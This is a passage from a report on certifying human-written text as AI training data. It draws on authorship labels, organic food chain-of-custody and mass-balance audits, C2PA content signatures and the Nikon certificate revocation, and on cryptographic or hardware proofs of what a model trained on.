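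The strictest definition comes from music. The Musical Form Institute's Certificate of Embodied Production covers recordings made without generative AI, pitch correction or grid correction, which moves notes onto an exact beat. Many pop records from long before generative AI would not qualify. Jeffrey Anthony, the institute's director, argues in Hypebot's *'Human-First' Needs More Than Just a Checkbox* (2026) that all three practices take control of the final sound away from the musicians. He compares the certificate to organic certification because the institute publishes a standard, evaluates applicants and can revoke the mark. The banned practices are more specific than "human-made", so a certifier could look for them in the recording session's files.

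### A human draft that a model polished

Suppose a consultant writes a 1,000-word article about water prices and asks a chatbot to improve the flow. The model keeps every argument in order but rewords 60 of the 70 sentences. The consultant reads the result, agrees with it and publishes it. The article is now AI-assisted text, meaning text that a person wrote and a model then edited, rewrote or partly drafted. Most existing labels are for books, but their rules can be applied to the article.

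| Label | Result for the polished article | Deciding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Authors Guild, current rules | Refused | AI may correct errors but not rewrite full sentences |
| Writers' Union of Canada | Probably refused | AI may assist only if it does not generate text |
| German children's publishers | Probably refused | Text must come from human authors |
| Books by People | Depends on the reviewers | Manuscript history should show the human draft and the sudden change after it |
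| Proudly Human | Refused | Applicants may not use AI to rewrite sentences |
| MadeByHumans | Probably "AI Assisted" | Publishers can display a separate badge for such work |
| Verify My Writing | Depends on the detector | Human score must be at least 95 |
| Authortegrity, now on hold | Probably accepted | A person must have originally written or created at least half |

Two entries are marked "probably refused" because the rules are loosely worded. The Canadian union permits grammar tools, and the consultant could honestly consider polishing a thorough grammar check. For the schemes that test text, the result also depends on how well detectors recognise polished text, which is harder to detect than text a model wrote from scratch.

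The Guild's answer has changed. An earlier version of the Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, from after the March expansion, said that a full AI edit "may or may not" keep a book within the limit. It suggested asking whether a human editor who made the same changes could claim to be a co-author. Copy editors who smooth out sentences normally can't, so the consultant would have had a reasonable case. Both versions have the same one-sentence definition, which allows a trifling amount of AI text. Two books could therefore carry the same mark under different rules, and a data buyer could tell them apart only if the certificate gave the date of the rules.

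A percentage threshold like Authortegrity's 50% rule is harder to apply to text than to food. A baker can weigh the flour before mixing it, but nobody can tell from the final version of the consultant's article how much the model changed. The certifier would need to compare it with the original draft, and if the test is what was "originally written" by a human, the article might count as 100% human even though the model reworded most of it.

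The reverse case, in which a person edits a model's draft, is also common. Abu-Fadel's article about MadeByHumans is an example, since its publisher, The Media Copilot, uses AI to draft such posts and has editors revise them. The Guild would refuse a book made this way, however careful the editing.

### The dispute over their value

Jane Friedman, who reports on the publishing business, objected to the Guild's expansion because she considers certification without independent verification "not meaningful". She was less worried about scammers than about established authors who are not fully honest about their AI use. After talking to a few small presses that run Pangram on their authors' work, she guessed that 25% to 50% of nonfiction books now contain some AI-generated or AI-assisted text, though she acknowledges that this is a hunch. Writer Beware calls honour-system labels deceptive because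 the public will assume that someone has checked.

Mary Rasenberger, the Guild's chief executive, replied that most authors are honest and that few would risk liability of hundreds of thousands of dollars for a logo. She added that contracts, not tests, are the usual way to enforce a licensed trademark. The Guild's FAQ argues similarly that publishers rely on an author's signed promise that a book is original, and that nobody calls those contracts an honour system. The Guild knows of no detector accurate enough to use, but would consider adopting one that was.

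The comparison with publishing contracts is reasonable up to a point, but a publisher usually knows the author and has its own money at stake, so it has reason to notice problems. Readers have neither advantage. A penalty deters people only if they expect to be caught. The Guild does not check manuscripts because no reliable test exists, and without one it is also hard to catch anyone later. Rasenberger puts the cost of any lawsuit at six figures or more, so paying for one would take the fees from at least 10,000 non-member titles.

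Honest authors can also mislabel their work. A commenter on Friedman's article pointed out that a manuscript may take years, and an author may not remember whether a chatbot once fixed a paragraph, or know whether an early editor used one. Similarly, a farmer may not remember or know what was sprayed on a field two years ago, which is why organic farms must keep records. None of the schemes that rely on an author's promise requires such records.

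Friedman also fears that authors will use the Guild's reporting system to accuse rivals they dislike. Rasenberger's reply did not address this directly. Alan Finkel, co-founder of Proudly Human, told the Reuters Institute that his organisation does not act on complaints automatically and first talks to the person making them. When a work fails its tests, Proudly Human tells the applicant only that it could not confirm human authorship. This is a sensible policy for any data certifier because it avoids turning a refusal into a public finding of fraud.

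The evidence that readers want such labels is thin. Friedman knew of no study showing that certified books sell better, and thought publishers showed little interest, though the 18 German-language publishers have since begun working together. Ponsford (2026), in *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool to stop AI fakes before publication*, reports a survey of more than 200 publishers, editors and journalists in which 87% expected a human-made guarantee to increase readers' trust. But the respondents would benefit from the guarantee, and none were answering as readers. In a Reuters Institute survey in six countries, a third of respondents were comfortable with AI writing the text of an article. Friedman's copy editor, who reads a lot of fiction, told her she would value a label that proved more than an automated check does.

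Some critics would rather label AI-generated books, because if only a few books in a shop carry a human-made mark, customers may suspect the rest. The Guild agrees and has campaigned for labels on AI-generated books since 2023. Rasenberger says that Amazon now requires authors to disclose AI content to the company but does not pass this on to shoppers.

Austrian publishers have rejected a blanket AI-free sticker as unworkable and instead written a duty to disclose AI use into a model contract, according to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026). Entangled Text sells AI writing tools, so it stands to gain if such stickers fail. But contractual disclosure may suit data buyers better than a sticker, which reduces a complicated history to yes or no. Under the contract, the author must describe how AI was used, and the buyer can decide whether that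 is acceptable.

Anthony's objection to self-declared labels in music also applies to data. Musicians banned by one distributor for making false claims can move to another that doesn't investigate them. Suppliers of training data could likewise switch buyers unless the main buyers insisted on the same rules.

### A definition for training data

At least one of these schemes, Created by Humans, already has AI companies as customers and licenses books to them on authors' behalf. According to Publishers Weekly's *Created by Humans Launches AI Rights Platform for Authors* (2025), the platform confirms an author's identity, and the author then ticks a box stating that no AI was used in creating the text. One of its founders promised AI companies a "very clean database". Taken literally, the statement could exclude a book whose author used a modern spell-checker, so authors presumably decide for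 themselves what it covers. The ticked box is also weak evidence for a buyer who plans to reuse the data for years.

The buyer of a novel may care about who had the ideas, whether a human is speaking to them and whether a writer earned the money. A developer cares mainly about the wording, since that is what the model learns from, so the two would disagree about some books. If a model planned a novel and a person wrote every sentence, the Guild would now probably refuse to certify it, but a developer could accept it. The supplier should still disclose the planning, because plots might become less varied if many writers took them from the same few models. A ghostwritten memoir might disappoint a reader who believed the name on the cover, but a person wrote it, so it is still good human-origin text.

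A model generates all the English words in a machine translation of a Portuguese novel, though readers may still regard the book as the novelist's. The Guild handles this well by treating a translation as a separate work that needs its own certificate.

The Guild's current rule on editing, without its rules on plots and covers, is the most useful starting point for text. A document would count as human-origin if people chose its wording. Software could correct spelling, punctuation and grammar word by word, and could transcribe speech, since the speaker has already chosen the words. A document would not qualify if a model drafted, reworded or translated more than a trivial part of it, even if a person approved every change. A certifier could publish and update a list of permitted tools and uses, as USDA does for farm substances.

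The consultant's article is still worth keeping, because the experiments on synthetic pretraining data found that reworded human text can make training more efficient, and some developers would want it. MadeByHumans already separates AI-assisted from AI-generated work. A data certifier could do the same, much as the organic rules have separate labels for products with at least 95% and at least 70% organic ingredients. Buyers who wanted an archive of human wording could then leave out the AI-assisted documents, and others could buy them knowingly.

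If a document fails the definition, the certifier should count every word of it toward the lot's tolerance. In a lot of 1,000 essays of equal length, a 5% tolerance would allow 50 that fail, whether a model wrote them or only polished them. This overstates the amount of AI wording in polished essays, but the certifier doesn't have to recover each author's draft to work out which words the model changed.

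Suppliers would also need an equivalent of the farm's plan. A newspaper could state which AI tools staff may use and at what stage, where it stores drafts, and how it separates agency copy from its own reporting. An inspector could then check the plan against the paper's software accounts and a sample of its drafts, which is more practical than judging from a finished article whether a person wrote it.

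## Chain of custody: following a product or a file back to its source

A newspaper's plan covers only what happens inside the newspaper. Its articles then go to partner sites, scrapers and data brokers, and a developer may receive them a year later with no sign of where they came from. Organic corn can lose its history in the same way between the farm and the feed mill. Certifiers try to prevent this by requiring a chain of custody, a record of who held the product and how it was changed between the producer and the final buyer.

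### From the corn field to the egg carton

USDA's 2023 rule uses corn's route from field to egg farm to show where the old system had gaps. Corn can lose its organic status at almost any stop, often by accident. A warehouse may fumigate it, or a truck may still hold ordinary grain from its last load. Lost paperwork has the same effect, because a seller who cannot show where the corn came from cannot sell it as organic, even if nothing has contaminated it.

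| Stop on the route | What can go wrong | Certificate needed since March 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks, trains and barges | Leftovers from an earlier load | No |
| Grain elevator | Mixing with ordinary corn | Yes |
| Trader | False records, or an order to mix or fumigate | Yes |
| Warehouse for loose grain | Mixing or fumigation | Yes |
| Broker who arranges the sale | Buyer and seller never learn each other's names | Yes |
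| Importer | Ordinary grain arrives under an organic label | Yes, and the grain needs an import certificate |
| Egg distributor | Someone opens or relabels the packs | Not if the eggs stay in sealed retail packs |

USDA rejected many businesses' argument that a firm cannot harm grain it never touches, because a trader can forge records or tell a warehouse to mix two loads. In one fraud case, people who had lost their organic certificates set up new brokerage firms, which did not need certificates at the time.

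Carriers remain exempt from certification because Congress gave USDA authority over selling, processing and packaging organic food, but not over moving it. Moving loose grain straight from a train to a barge counts as transport, but unloading it into a silo on the way requires a certificate. The certified business responsible for the grain has to document the journey, for instance with a signed statement that the truck was cleaned.

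These documents form an audit trail, which is a set of records sufficient to establish a product's source, changes of ownership and transport. Each certified business must keep records back to the last certified operation. A feed mill that buys corn from a certified trader therefore needs papers for every uncertified carrier between them, but it does not need to know which farm grew the corn. The trader keeps the records back to its own certified supplier.

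Certifiers can follow the whole chain because the rule requires them to trace high-risk products across several businesses and to share the information they need with each other in confidence. This would suit data brokers, who may not want customers to know their sources. A certifier could trace an article back to its publisher without telling the developer who published it.

Bulk containers, from crates to rail cars and silos, must now be labeled as organic and carry a lot number or other code that links them to their records. Retail packs with visible organic labels don't need the extra wording. To keep costs down, USDA decided not to require tamper-evident seals, so an inspector can use the code to find the right records but can't tell from it whether the silo still holds the grain they describe. If an elevator has blended corn from thirty farms, the inspector can trace the corn only to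 the thirty as a group.

### Import certificates

Since March 2024, USDA has required an import certificate for every organic import. Before that, it required them only for goods from some countries whose organic standards it accepted as equivalent. The exporter asks its certifier for a certificate, and the certifier checks the goods and enters the details in USDA's public database of certified operations. The database generates a unique number, which the exporter passes to the importer, who files it with US customs directly or through a broker.

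USDA can then compare what certifiers approved with what arrived. It can spot a number that no certifier issued, a cargo larger than the approved quantity, or an exporter that has lost its certificate. A similar comparison would be easy to build for data, since brokers already deliver to developers electronically.

The link between a certificate and a particular load can be loose. A certifier may issue one certificate for a whole season, up to a maximum quantity, which suits trucks that cross from Mexico several times a week. According to the Canadian Food Inspection Agency, some details can be edited after issue, including the estimated weight and the container and lot numbers. The certificate's reliability also depends on the exporter's certifier, which designs its own procedure for checking the goods.

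Tucker, the organic programme's head, reported an early result that "up to 95 percent" of import certificates were valid. Non-GMO Report's *Organic farmers, certifiers express concerns about USDA Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule* (2025) took the quotation from an advocacy group's account of interviews by Farm Progress, a trade publication. The figure is encouraging but vague, since "up to" gives only a maximum. It also covers only paperwork, so a properly issued certificate would count as valid even if the cargo were ordinary corn. The same article reports that the programme's staff has doubled since 2017 and that certifiers are raising fees to cover longer and more frequent inspections.

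Nichols, in *Imports Arriving in the U.S. Without a Valid NOP Import Certificate*, tells importers certified by CCOF to report the exporter, its certifier and the lot number when a shipment lacks a valid certificate, and to show that they did not sell the goods as organic. The government also acts at the border, and in 2025 it diverted some imports to the ordinary market.

### Marking the cheese itself

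Corn carries no mark, so tracing it depends entirely on its paperwork. Each wheel of Parmigiano Reggiano, the Italian PDO cheese, has carried its own identification since 2002. The producers' body, Consorzio del Parmigiano Reggiano (2022), describes a plate made of casein, a milk protein, with a unique sequential code. The plate is edible and, according to ESM Magazine, also has a QR code.

In 2022 the consortium began embedding a chip smaller than a grain of salt in some plates. A scanner reads the chip's serial number, which leads to a digital record of the wheel. The consortium planned to test 100,000 wheels in the second quarter of that year, and Fortune (2023) reported that more than 100,000 chips were in place by August 2023. That is about 2.5% of one year's production, based on the figure of 4 million wheels in Ingredients Network's *Parmesan partnership to put ‘blockchain ready’ digital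 chip on all cheese wheels*. The consortium told the same outlet it did not plan to put chips in the portions consumers buy.

The mark protects the cheese only until someone cuts or grates the wheel. Text loses this kind of protection very early. A publisher can attach a record to a file, but a scraper copies only the words.

### Keeping certified goods apart

Certification schemes across industries use four methods to connect what a producer made with what a buyer receives. The methods differ in how much mixing they allow.

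Identity preservation keeps a product separate from all others so that the buyer can trace it to one producer, as with a whole wheel of Parmigiano. In a dataset, every document would keep a code that leads to its publisher and, if the publisher allows it, to its writer. This would be expensive for grain, because each farm's crop would need its own silo, but text would need little extra storage. A common type of hash takes up 32 bytes, so hashes for a billion documents would need 32 gigabytes, about half a percent of the space the documents would fill at 1,000 words each.

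Segregation, the method used for organic corn, lets certified goods from many producers mix with each other but not with anything uncertified. A developer could merge articles from 200 certified publishers and know that every article came from a certified source, but not which one. If one publisher turned out to be selling chatbot text, the developer would have to throw away the whole collection or keep the bad articles.

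The third method is mixing with accounting, which the palm oil trade allows. A processor mixes certified and ordinary oil and may sell as certified only as much oil as it bought certified. The industry calls this "mass balance", which is different from the mass-balance audit that organic inspectors run on goods that must stay separate. Under the same rule, a data broker could buy 300 million words of certified text and 700 million words from the open web, shuffle them together and sell 300 million words as certified. Its books would balance, but if 5% of the certified words and 24% of the others were AI text, about 18% of what the buyer got would be AI text.

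Traded certificates completely separate the claim from the goods. A household can buy wind power certificates and still receive the same electricity as its neighbours. A developer could likewise train on scraped text and buy certificates for an equal number of human-written words. The writers would earn money, which may be worthwhile in itself, but the model's training data would not change.

Mixing with accounting and traded certificates make sense when the buyer wants to change how a distant producer behaves and doesn't care which oil or electricity arrives. A developer worried about model collapse cares about the words themselves, so a human-origin certificate should require at least segregation. An archive that the developer will reuse for years should have identity preservation, which costs little and lets the developer remove a bad supplier's files later.

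### Fingerprints for a billion documents

Checking a billion fingerprints one by one would be clumsy. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a proposal for paying data suppliers, describes a standard solution called a Merkle tree. The method computes a fingerprint, or hash, for each document, then repeatedly joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until a single hash, called the root, remains. A change to any document also changes the root.

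A supplier can deposit the root with a certifier before the sale. To prove later that a particular article was in the collection, the supplier gives the article's hash and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree, without revealing any other article. A tree of a billion articles has about 30 levels, so the proof is smaller than a kilobyte. Adding a random number to each article before computing its hash stops outsiders from guessing what it contains.

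The root binds a developer to a list of files, but it does not show that the training run used those files, or only those. The proposal therefore goes too far when it treats the root as binding the developer to the exact data used in training.

### What a signature on a photograph proves

Image, audio and video files can carry a fuller record called a manifest, which is signed and states where the file came from and what was done to it. The main standard for manifests comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that calls them Content Credentials.

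A news photo could collect several manifests on its way to the reader. The camera attaches the first when it takes the picture. According to Nikon's manual, this manifest can include the camera, the date and time, and the photographer. An editing program then adds a manifest that lists the original photo as an "ingredient" and the crop as an "action". The publisher signs the finished version. Slides from LF Decentralized Trust (2025) also show separate entries for the creator's identity and for AI training and data mining, so one file could hold both evidence of its history and information about its permitted use.

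To sign a file, a device computes the file's hash and combines it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key produced the signature and that the file has not changed since. According to C2PA, even an accidental change breaks the link between the signature and the file. A certificate connects the key to a known camera model or program. C2PA keeps a list of authorities whose certificates it accepts, and according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, approved checking tools must consult it. C2PA (2025) describes a similar list for services that date-stamp files.

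This resembles organic oversight, with C2PA acting as the accreditor and the authorities as the certifiers. But an organic inspector visits the farm, while C2PA's evaluators examine a product's security and how well it follows the standard. A certificate shows that the camera or program passed, but it doesn't show whether the person using it is honest. The World Privacy Forum notes that C2PA does not aim to determine directly whether content is trustworthy.

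A valid signature therefore identifies who or what signed a file and shows that nobody has altered it since, but it cannot show that a person made the contents. Someone can photograph a screen that displays an AI-generated picture, and a camera that has not been tampered with will sign the photo. This is even easier with text, because a writer can paste a chatbot's essay into a document and sign it.

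### Nikon's revoked certificates

In August 2025 Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera, and within days a photographer, Adam Horshack, found a way to misuse it. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how Horshack later used AI to generate an image of a pug flying an airliner and converted it into Nikon's file format. When he used the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one, the camera signed the AI image as its own photograph.

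Nikon confirmed the problem on September 4, suspended the service and then revoked every certificate it had issued. It told customers that the credentials on their pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Honest photographers lost their proof too, because nobody could tell from the signatures which pictures were real.

The revocation had less effect than it should have. Cameras that did not synchronise with Nikon's online service kept their certificates and could still sign. Common checking tools also did not look for revoked certificates by default, so the pug image still passed. When Horshack turned the check on, his images failed. He asked the developers of one widely used tool to make the check automatic, a change Nikon could not make itself.

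A developer who collects signed images should therefore keep each signer's identity with the file and check for revocations again before every training run, since a revocation can come after purchase. A revocation that comes after training is too late to keep the image out of that run. Investigators faced a similar problem in 2017, when they found that farms had already received about 21 million pounds of a falsely labelled soybean shipment, mostly as feed.

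Accepting only signed files would also be a mistake. The World Privacy Forum warns that the absence of C2PA data can count against content. Most cameras do not sign their files, and a developer who rejected unsigned pictures would lose nearly all photographs from before the 2020s, which are the least likely to be AI-generated.

### One article on its way to a model

Suppose the consultant from the earlier example writes another article about water prices, this time without a chatbot. A trade magazine publishes it, a data broker buys the magazine's archive, and a developer buys the broker's collection. The developer's software then splits the collection into shards, the large files used to train a model. At each stage, a claim of human authorship can be lost or falsely added.

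| Stage | How the claim gets lost | How someone could invent it |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | Sends the final text and deletes the drafts | Signs a chatbot's article |
| Magazine | An editor uses AI to rewrite a passage and nobody records it | Signs agency copy as its own work |
| Data broker | Exports the words without the manifest | Puts the magazine's name on other text |
| Cleaning | Changes a quotation mark, so the hash no longer matches | Rewords text and keeps the old record |
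| Deduplication | Keeps an unsigned copy and deletes the signed one | Gives a rewritten copy the original's record |
| Translation | A model chooses the new words, so the text no longer qualifies | Leaves the human-origin label on the translation |
| Merging into shards | Drops the document codes | Adds uncertified text to a certified lot |

Fraud at the broker's stage would most resemble the Minnesota farmer's, because a broker can hold a genuine contract with the magazine while filling the order with model-generated text. A public supplier register, like USDA's database, would make this harder by listing certified publishers with their signing keys, the dates their certificates were valid and the kinds of material the certificates cover. If the magazine signs each article, the broker cannot pass off other text as the magazine's without stealing its key.

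The cleaning stage needs a log that records each document's hash before and after every change, along with the version of the program that made the change. An inspector could then run the same program on a thousand of the original articles and compare the hashes. Ordinary cleaning software gives the same output every time, so any mismatch would need an explanation. Food inspectors can't repeat a processing step this way, because milling uses up the original corn.

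Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, propose a manifest that covers much of the chain of custody. It links the data sources, processing steps, licences and a running count of how much the training has used from each source. A developer could use these counts to enforce a tolerance, for example by stopping the run when uncertified text reaches 5%.

Deduplication can also catch fraud. Web text often exists in many copies, and the software that finds them could collect each copy's record before deleting the duplicates. If two certified suppliers both claim to have produced the same article, either one licensed it from the other or one of them is lying, and a certifier could ask to see the contract. By contrast, two buyers of organic corn can't tell that a seller used the same field to justify both their deliveries unless someone compares the paperwork.

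Developers routinely clean, deduplicate and merge training data, and they usually have little reason to preserve records that don't improve the model. They would therefore have to attach the document codes at the start, because reattaching them after the shards are shuffled is much harder.

### Proving what a model trained on

A developer who buys certified text for its own use knows what it put into the model. Customers who buy access to the model don't know this, and neither do regulators or publishers whose contracts restrict the use of their archives. They would need some link between the finished model and the declared data.

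The strictest approach uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing its inputs. A developer could in principle prove every step of training this way and keep both the data and the model secret, but the obstacle is computing time. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an older image-recognition network. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years to prove.

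Their own method avoids this by leaving training out of the proof. The developer locks in the model's weights, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the locked model predicts them. Proving the main operations takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. But a model trained mostly on AI text could also predict the test texts well, so the proof can't show that the training data came from people.

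Other researchers do try to prove the link between a model and its training data. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a model to an approved dataset without proving how the model was trained. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can later request calculations on both. For human-origin data, an auditor could ask what share of the documents carried a valid signature from a registered supplier. The obstacle is again the amount of computation needed to prove the training.

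For the narrower job of adjusting a finished model, Akgül and colleagues report 17 to 31 seconds of proving per step, so 10,000 steps would take two to four days. Their method changes only a small set of added parameters, so it could cover some post-training but not pretraining.

Special hardware is much faster. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the computer's owner cannot read or alter, then sign a report of what ran there. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, used such Intel processors and Nvidia chips to attest to datasets and training, adding less than 11% to the time taken by common operations. Training software reads documents in random order from disks outside the sealed area, so they used a hash that gives the same result in any order. The guarantee depends on trust in the chips and does not cover physical attacks, such as tapping the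 wires to the memory, which is a serious gap when the party being checked owns the building. *OVIG* (2026) likewise calls such hardware an incomplete trust boundary.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, rely on spot checks. A model learns in many small steps, each using a batch of text. Their software records a fingerprint of the model before and after every step, together with a hash of the batch, and signs the records into a chain that nobody can reorder. It then repeats a random sample of steps to check whether the declared batch turns the earlier model into the later one. Training a 2-billion-parameter model took at most 19% longer.

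In the tests, the software repeated 1% of the training steps. If repeating a false step is enough to expose it, a developer who slipped undeclared text into 100 steps would have a 63% chance of being caught, and one who did so in 460 steps would have a 99% chance. A developer who cheated in a single step would almost certainly not be caught, but a certificate with a 5% tolerance doesn't need to catch one bad batch in a long run.

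For human-origin claims, detecting undeclared data matters more than confirming declared data. A developer could train on the whole certified archive and then add a trillion words of chatbot output. Liu and Sharma found that their method could reliably detect such additions, but an older statistical method, which looks for signs that a model has learned the declared text, could not.

Their method has limits too. The recording software runs on the developer's own machines, and they assume the developer cannot tamper with a scrambled program inside that software. They tested models of up to 2 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones. They could replace the scrambled program with cryptographic proofs, but the method would lose much of its speed.

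Until these methods work at full scale, a certifier could inspect a developer much as it would a feed mill. The developer would deposit the root of its training collection before the run starts, and inspectors would compare it with the purchase records, the processing logs and the shards on disk. A dishonest developer could still train on something else, but it would have to hide the files, the computing time and the staff who knew. Neither these inspections nor a flawless proof of training would catch a supplier who had signed chatbot text as human work, because the records would all match and the proof would only confirm that the model was trained on that text.

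## Comparing quantities sold with quantities that could have been produced

A supplier who passes off chatbot text as human work can keep flawless records of every file but may struggle to explain how a small staff wrote so much. Organic inspectors look for the same kind of mismatch in grain, mainly through mass-balance audits, which check that a business did not sell more certified goods than it produced or bought.

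### Adding up the corn

The inspector chooses a product and a period, then tests whether

opening stock + certified production + certified purchases − losses ≥ certified sales + closing stock

Suppose a farm starts the year with 5,000 bushels of organic corn. It harvests 40,000, buys 10,000 from a certified neighbour and loses 1,000 to drying and spoilage, which leaves 54,000. If 4,000 bushels remain at the end of the year, the farm can have sold at most 50,000 as organic. If its invoices for organic corn add up to 65,000, it has to explain where the other 15,000 came from.

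In 2023 USDA wrote a yearly check of quantities into section 205.403 of its organic regulations (eCFR, *Subpart E—Certification*). Inspectors must verify that quantities "produced or purchased account for organic product and ingredients used, stored, sold, or transported".

Inspectors don't have to compare quantities for every product a business sells. USDA lets certifiers choose some products based on risk, or a single ingredient from a multi-ingredient product. In *Organic Audit*, a discussion on a food-safety forum, one participant describes auditors tracking one ingredient through a few months of deliveries, use and waste. A company whose milk powder passes this check could therefore still be cheating on cocoa.

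The EU has required a similar check since January 2022. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/771* (2021), inspectors look at this year's yield, last year's yield, and the amount of organic goods that the business sold as ordinary ones. Without the last figure, a farm could sell 10,000 bushels of organic corn as ordinary corn, then buy 10,000 ordinary bushels and sell those as organic, and its organic sales would still not exceed its harvest.

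The audit is only as reliable as the harvest figure, which the farmer supplies. The farm with 65,000 bushels of sales could make its books balance by reporting a harvest of 55,000 bushels instead of 40,000. To catch this, an inspector needs to know the size of the fields. On 300 acres, a harvest of 40,000 bushels is 133 an acre, and 55,000 is 183. If nearby organic farms average 130, the inspector would have reason to question the higher yield.

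USDA calls this comparison yield analysis. A training notice, USDA's *Organic Integrity Learning Center*, describes it as showing whether a farm "could feasibly produce the amount of product marketed and sold". The 2023 rule recommends yield analysis but does not require it. The analysis can also be inconclusive, since a farm that claims 145 bushels an acre may just have had a good year.

Buyers could do some of this arithmetic themselves. Randy Constant, who ran the largest known organic grain fraud in the US, sold more than 11.5 million bushels between 2010 and 2017. According to *Randy Constant and Three Others Sentenced to Federal Prison* (2019), over 90% of it was falsely labelled, and his 2016 sales equalled about 7% of the comparable organic corn grown in the US. The Real Organic Project's *The Great Organic Food Fraud* discusses a suggestion from a New Yorker article on the case to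 print a farm's certified acreage on its certificate. A buyer offered 100,000 bushels from a 200-acre farm would then know something was wrong, because no farm grows 500 bushels of corn an acre across all its fields.

Participants at a 2023 workshop on organic policy suggested that farms also state projected yields and sales in the plans they file with certifiers, according to Arizona State University's *Workbooks and Survey* (2023). An inspector could then compare a farm's invoices with a figure the farmer gave before knowing how much the farm would sell.

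### Harvests that were too large

The best evidence that quantity checks find fraud comes from the countries around the Black Sea, which in 2016 supplied about half of US organic grain and oilseed imports by value. Industry groups suspected fraud and asked USDA to investigate particular ships. Officials traced every shipment back to certified farms and handlers, so they found no proof of fraud in the paperwork.

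Officials then reviewed all certified organic grain and oilseed producers in three countries, according to USDA's *Organic Oversight and Enforcement Update* (2019). Frühschütz, in *USA suspends Control Union of Turkish Office*, names the countries as Russia, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Officials compared each farm's records with regional yields and international weather models, and found a pattern of organic farms reporting yields far above the regional averages. Frühschütz puts the excess at up to 300%, or four times the local average, but Koory (2019), in *Revocation of accreditation of the Control Union Certifications Turkey office marks progress*, attributes the 300% to a single producer.

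By May 2019, at least 180 operations in the region, 60% of the total, had lost their organic certification. The region's share of the value of US organic grain and oilseed imports fell from 49% in 2016 to 21% in 2018.

The yield analysis cannot account for all the lost certificates, because USDA counted losses from 2016 but carried out the analysis in 2018 and 2019, and trained certifiers to do their own only in autumn 2018. Koory points to a 2017 Washington Post article on fraudulent imports, after which shipments of Black Sea soybeans declined. In 2018 US authorities turned away a cargo of corn because plant-health rules banned whole corn from the countries where it grew. At least five operations linked to the company involved then gave up their certificates, according to the Cornucopia Institute, a campaign group. In his testimony to Congress, *Statement by Greg Ibach* (2019), the USDA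 under secretary credited joint work by three agencies.

USDA also suspended the Turkish office of the certifier Control Union, affecting nearly 200 clients. The *Notice of Suspension of Accreditation* (2019) dates from May, too late to explain the earlier decline. But the office had failed an audit in 2017, so its clients may have expected trouble.

Losing a certificate does not prove fraud either. Ibach said in one passage that operations had "surrendered" certification, and some may have left because the extra scrutiny cost more than the organic premium. The trade also partly recovered: Koory reports that organic corn imports from the region rose 42% in the first eight months of the 2018/19 season, though total organic corn imports were still below their peak.

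Even so, tracing the shipments had found nothing, while the yield comparison gave officials specific farms and certifiers to investigate. USDA then told certifiers in the region to estimate harvests from the area planted and to visit half of the grain and oilseed producers before the end of the year. According to Brownfield Ag News' *USDA weeding out bad organic players*, Ibach described mismatched numbers as a reason to pursue farmers and certifiers. A quantity check is best used this way, as grounds for investigation, because an odd total may have an innocent cause.

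### Quotas and numbered labels

Some PDOs limit in advance how much can be produced. The rules for Chianti Classico, an Italian wine, allow at most 52.5 hectolitres per hectare of vineyard, enough to fill 7,000 bottles. Every bottle must carry a numbered government seal, and a winery receives only enough seals for the wine that has passed inspection. To sell ordinary wine as Chianti Classico, it would have to forge seals or take them from its own genuine bottles. The consortium for Parmigiano Reggiano also sets milk quotas, mainly to stop overproduction from pushing down prices.

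A data certifier could copy this by giving each supplier an annual allowance of words. The supplier would register a fingerprint of each new document, and the register would deduct the document's length from the allowance. Unlike a seal, which can go on only one bottle, a number in a file can be copied, so the register would have to reject any number already used for a different document.

### Two hundred writers and 120 million words

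Suppose a supplier has 200 registered writers, and its certifier accepts that each can write 1,000 words a day on 220 days a year. Together they can supply 44 million words a year. If the supplier sells 120 million words as that year's human writing, it must account for the 76 million words above that limit.

Some explanations for an excess are innocent. The delivery may include older articles from the supplier's archive or text bought from another certified supplier, and contracts and date records could confirm either. The supplier may also have sold the same text several times. If three buyers each take the full 44 million words, sales total 132 million words without any fraud. The inspector must therefore count each text only once, however many times it was sold, and check that the total word count does not exceed the opening archive plus new writing and certified purchases.

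If the 200 writers produced all 120 million words, they averaged 600,000 each for the year, or about 2,700 per working day. Some novelists and news writers keep up that pace for weeks at a time, but it is much harder to believe that 200 people did so for a whole year. The most a writer could plausibly produce depends on the kind of writing, so the certifier needs evidence for the limit it sets.

Published data on typing speed sets far too high a limit on how much a writer could produce. Someone who types 50 words a minute for eight hours produces 24,000 words, 24 times the assumed daily output of 1,000. Data on how fast people compose text would be more useful, but a certifier would need separate figures for news reports, fiction and sample answers for a chatbot.

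Payroll is better evidence because bank and tax records make payments harder to invent than documents. If the supplier says it pays writers 10 cents a word, 120 million words should have cost it $12 million. Payments of $4.4 million would cover only 44 million words. The comparison is less useful for salaried staff, whose pay does not vary with output.

Platform logs can show implausible speed as well as volume. A writer who logs in for 20 minutes and submits 5,000 words has averaged 250 words a minute, about five times normal typing speed. The writer may have pasted in text from another program, so the inspector would ask to see the original draft.

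A writer's past output can serve as a baseline, as last year's yield does in the EU check. A reporter who published 150 articles of 700 words in 2019 wrote about 105,000 words, so 400,000 words in 2026 would need an explanation. A buyer can make the same comparison for a whole website without registering anyone. If a news site goes from 40 articles a day to 400 with the same 60 reporters, the buyer can see the jump in public web archives.

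### Forgery at a human pace

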